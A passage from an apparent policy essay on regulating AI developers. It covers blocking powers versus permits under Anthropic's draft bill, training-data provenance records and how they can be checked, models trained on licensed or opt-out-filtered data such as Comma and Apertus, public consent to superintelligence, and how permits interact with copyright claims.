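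A permit and a blocking power differ mainly in who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 10% chance of enabling an attack that costs $50 billion within the next two years, for an expected harm of $5 billion. Under a permit system, the developer would have to show that the model is safe enough, and would probably fail. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that the attack is imminent. A judge could easily find that a 10% chance over two years doesn't meet that standard, and the model would stay on the market.

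*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement defending the standard by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino compared it to urgent action over workplace or chemical dangers, and argued that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, where it makes sense to weigh drawbacks against benefits, while a mistake with an advanced model might be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should stop the model first and argue about it afterwards.

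Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable, because an official who can stop any model can also threaten a company for political reasons. Cimino also accepted that the bar for blocking a model mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power. A court could guard against abuse by allowing a two-week block on modest evidence and demanding much stronger evidence for anything longer. The developer holds nearly all the information about how it trained the model, which is a good reason to make it produce its records early, as Mukherjee and Chang would in copyright cases, even if the government keeps the final burden of proof. Anthropic has said that it will revise the draft's wording on state laws.

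The sponsors of all these proposals present them as protection against dangerous systems, not as a way for authors to find out whether a developer took their books. A careful developer of Model P could therefore satisfy the main aim of each proposal.

### What a provenance record contains

A *provenance record* documents a model's origins. For each dataset, a useful one would list where, when and with whose permission the developer got it, what the developer removed, and whether another model wrote any of it. It would also show which earlier weights training started from, what training rewarded, what went wrong and who approved each stage. The record for a large model would be enormous, and most of it would interest only specialists.

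Digital fingerprints help regulators check a developer's record of its training data. A fingerprint is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and changing one letter of the file changes the number completely. If a developer deposits the fingerprints of its datasets with a regulator before training, it can't swap the files later without the regulator being able to detect it. But a matching fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed, not how the developer got it, so it can't distinguish a pirated novel from a licensed one.

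It is harder to find out what the developer left off the list. Researchers have proposed that a verifier retrain short stretches of the model from saved versions, using only the recorded data, and compare the results with the developer's actual weights. Suppose a developer divides its training into 1,000 stretches and uses unrecorded pirated books in ten of them. A verifier who reruns 20 stretches at random has about an 18% chance of including one of the ten. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would have to rerun about 260 of the 1,000. If the developer had mixed the books evenly through the data, rerunning a single stretch might be enough. The verifier would also have to allow for small differences in results between machines.

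Different people can check different parts of a record:

- **Rights holders** can confirm or deny that they granted a licence. They are the best judges of this, but they need to know that the developer claims to have one.
- **Independent evaluators** can inspect training logs and rerun parts of the training. Under Anthropic's draft the developer could choose and pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, and they would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
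- **Government inspectors** don't depend on the developer for their fees, and could demand access to data centres. They may lack the expertise, and they could misuse what they learn.
- **Courts** can compel a company to hand over its emails, which is how the public learned that Meta's staff had discussed LibGen. They act only after somebody sues.

A record can also be false even if no one at the company lied. When the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, it found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences the sites did give contained errors. Sometimes a person uploads someone else's book and marks it as free to use, and a developer then copies that label into its record in good faith. The Common Pile paper calls this kind of mislabelling licence laundering,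 and its dataset leaves out some large sources because their labels couldn't be trusted.

Disclosure rules also give developers a reason to be vague, because a company that names a pirate site in its public summary risks a lawsuit but may escape notice if it writes "publicly available books" instead. Lawmakers could reduce this by having companies give a detailed record to a regulator in confidence and by punishing a false record more heavily than the wrong it hides. Even then, people may not understand a complete record, as Anthropic found with its business-skills dataset.

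### Models built from permitted data

If developers could build a leading model entirely from data they had permission to use, a regulator could require them to do so with little burden on anyone. How close they are to being able to build one depends on what counts as permission.

The strictest standard is an open licence or expired copyright, and the Common Pile dataset meets it. Researchers trained the better of its two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on two trillion tokens, the same amount that Meta used for Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Comma scores about 50 and Llama 2 about 46, where guessing would score 25. Comma scores 44 to Llama 2's 26 on a standard coding test, but 64 to Llama 2's 76 on a test that asks how everyday situations are likely to continue. Its training data contains many research papers, government documents and code, but few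 of the blogs and hobby sites where people write about ordinary life.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and Comma is far behind later models. Even in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86 on MMLU. Size explains only part of the difference, because Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, barely larger than Comma, scores about 77. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times Comma's total. Earlier Qwen models generated some of those tokens, so even a developer that wanted to use the same method with licensed text would have to check what those models were trained on.

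Apertus meets a looser standard. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, applied the kind of opt-out filter that Fan and colleagues tested, and left some tokens out of the training signal to make long passages harder to memorise. The larger version averaged 67.5 on a group of general language tests, compared with 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It was well behind the best open models of the time in mathematics and code, and further behind the leading commercial ones.

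The Apertus team respected opt-outs, but the millions of site owners who had never written one hadn't agreed to anything. Someone who thinks authors must be asked would accept Comma and reject Apertus. A law that accepts opt-outs, as EU copyright law does for text and data mining, lets developers use about seven times as much text as Comma was trained on. That is probably why such laws appeal to governments that want both a domestic AI industry and some protection for authors.

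Developers can also buy data they lack, including printed books to scan, as Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* allows. Five million books of 100,000 words each would be roughly 650 billion tokens, about a third of what Comma was trained on. Adding them would improve Comma's data considerably, since edited prose is better than most web pages, but the total would still be far below 36 trillion tokens.

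Using only permitted data can have little downside for narrow tasks, as Li found with clinical trials. Nobody has shown whether permitted data is enough for a leading general model, because no company with a leading developer's budget has published a serious attempt. If a regulator required fully licensed data now, it would probably have to accept weaker models for some years, or developers would have to pay a lot for licences.

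### Whether the public has to agree

A developer that licensed all its training text might still lack the public's permission. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

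The first condition concerns safety, and better evidence could satisfy it. The second concerns authorisation. A patient can accept the risk of an operation because it falls on them, but a company that builds a system able to escape human control puts everybody at risk, and it can't ask eight billion people individually for consent. If people have a right to refuse such a risk, they can only use it collectively. This argument holds even if the system turns out well, just as someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire.

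The case for requiring public consent in advance is strongest where a mistake would be permanent, and weaker where a later government could reverse a system's effects. This argument would require prior approval for a superintelligence but not for a model that sorts invoices. One objection is that nobody demanded a vote on cars or the internet, which also changed the lives of people who never agreed to them. But governments regulated cars as the harm became clear, and people could correct many early mistakes.

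It is also unclear what would count as buy-in. The institute's own poll found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Answers to such questions depend on the wording, and most respondents have never had to weigh a ban against a possible cure for a disease. A law passed by an elected legislature is a clearer sign of consent. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Voters then elected a Democratic majority, and Wilkins reports that the bill is gaining support, though moderate Democrats may not back it.

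An American law would still leave out most of the people at risk. President Trump treats AI as a race that one country will win, and Roll Call notes that some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. If a less careful country would take over the work, a national ban might leave the public facing the same danger with less influence over it. That is a serious argument about whether a ban would succeed, but the prospect of another country doing the work doesn't mean the public has consented to it.

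Voters might authorise a dangerous system because its developer promised cheap medicine, or refuse a safe one because a film frightened them. The *Statement* avoids part of this problem by requiring both safety and authorisation. In Rawls's terms, it treats safety as having a right answer that a procedure may miss, and authorisation as existing only if the procedure took place.

### What a permit can settle

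An ordinary permit removes the government's own objection to an activity but leaves private claims unchanged. If residents vote to allow a bakery on their street, the baker still has no right to stolen flour. Likewise, if a regulator reviews Model P, finds it safe and issues a permit with full public support, the authors whose books the company pirated have as strong a complaint as before.

Drug regulators already work this way. The US Food and Drug Administration's approval of a drug as safe and effective is no defence against a claim of patent infringement. But patents can still delay approval. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug must state its position on each patent listed for the original. If it challenges one, it must notify the patent's owner, and if the owner sues within 45 days, the agency generally holds back approval for up to 30 months while a court decides the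 case, so the agency never has to judge the patent itself.

An AI regulator could borrow part of this. It could make a provenance record a condition of the permit, pass the relevant parts to rights holders, and leave any dispute to the courts. An automatic delay would be harder to justify. A drug usually has a handful of listed patents, while a model may be trained on the work of millions of authors. If any one of them could delay a release by filing a weak claim, Wilf-Townsend's "holdup" problem would return. A court could instead let the model go on sale and require the developer to set money aside for the authors, so that their claims would still be worth something if the company fails.

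If Model P's developer falsely told the regulator that it had licensed its books, the regulator has a reason to withdraw the permit even if the model has behaved perfectly, because it can no longer rely on anything else the company submitted, including the safety tests. A mistake by the regulator shouldn't have the same effect. When the American court struck down the 2020 crop rule, APHIS (2024), the Agriculture Department's plant health agency, announced that permits it had already issued under the rule remained valid, so developers who had relied on them in good faith kept their permission.

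A legislature can do more than a regulator because it can change what authors are entitled to. Since 1909, American law has let anyone record their own version of a song already on sale without the songwriter's permission, for a fee set by law. Congress could create a similar compulsory licence for AI training. It would make the copying lawful and get authors paid, and if Congress applied it to past copying, it could settle much of what Model P's developer owes. It wouldn't satisfy a novelist who had wanted to refuse, because Congress would be denying her the same choice the company had, although she would have had a vote in electing Congress.
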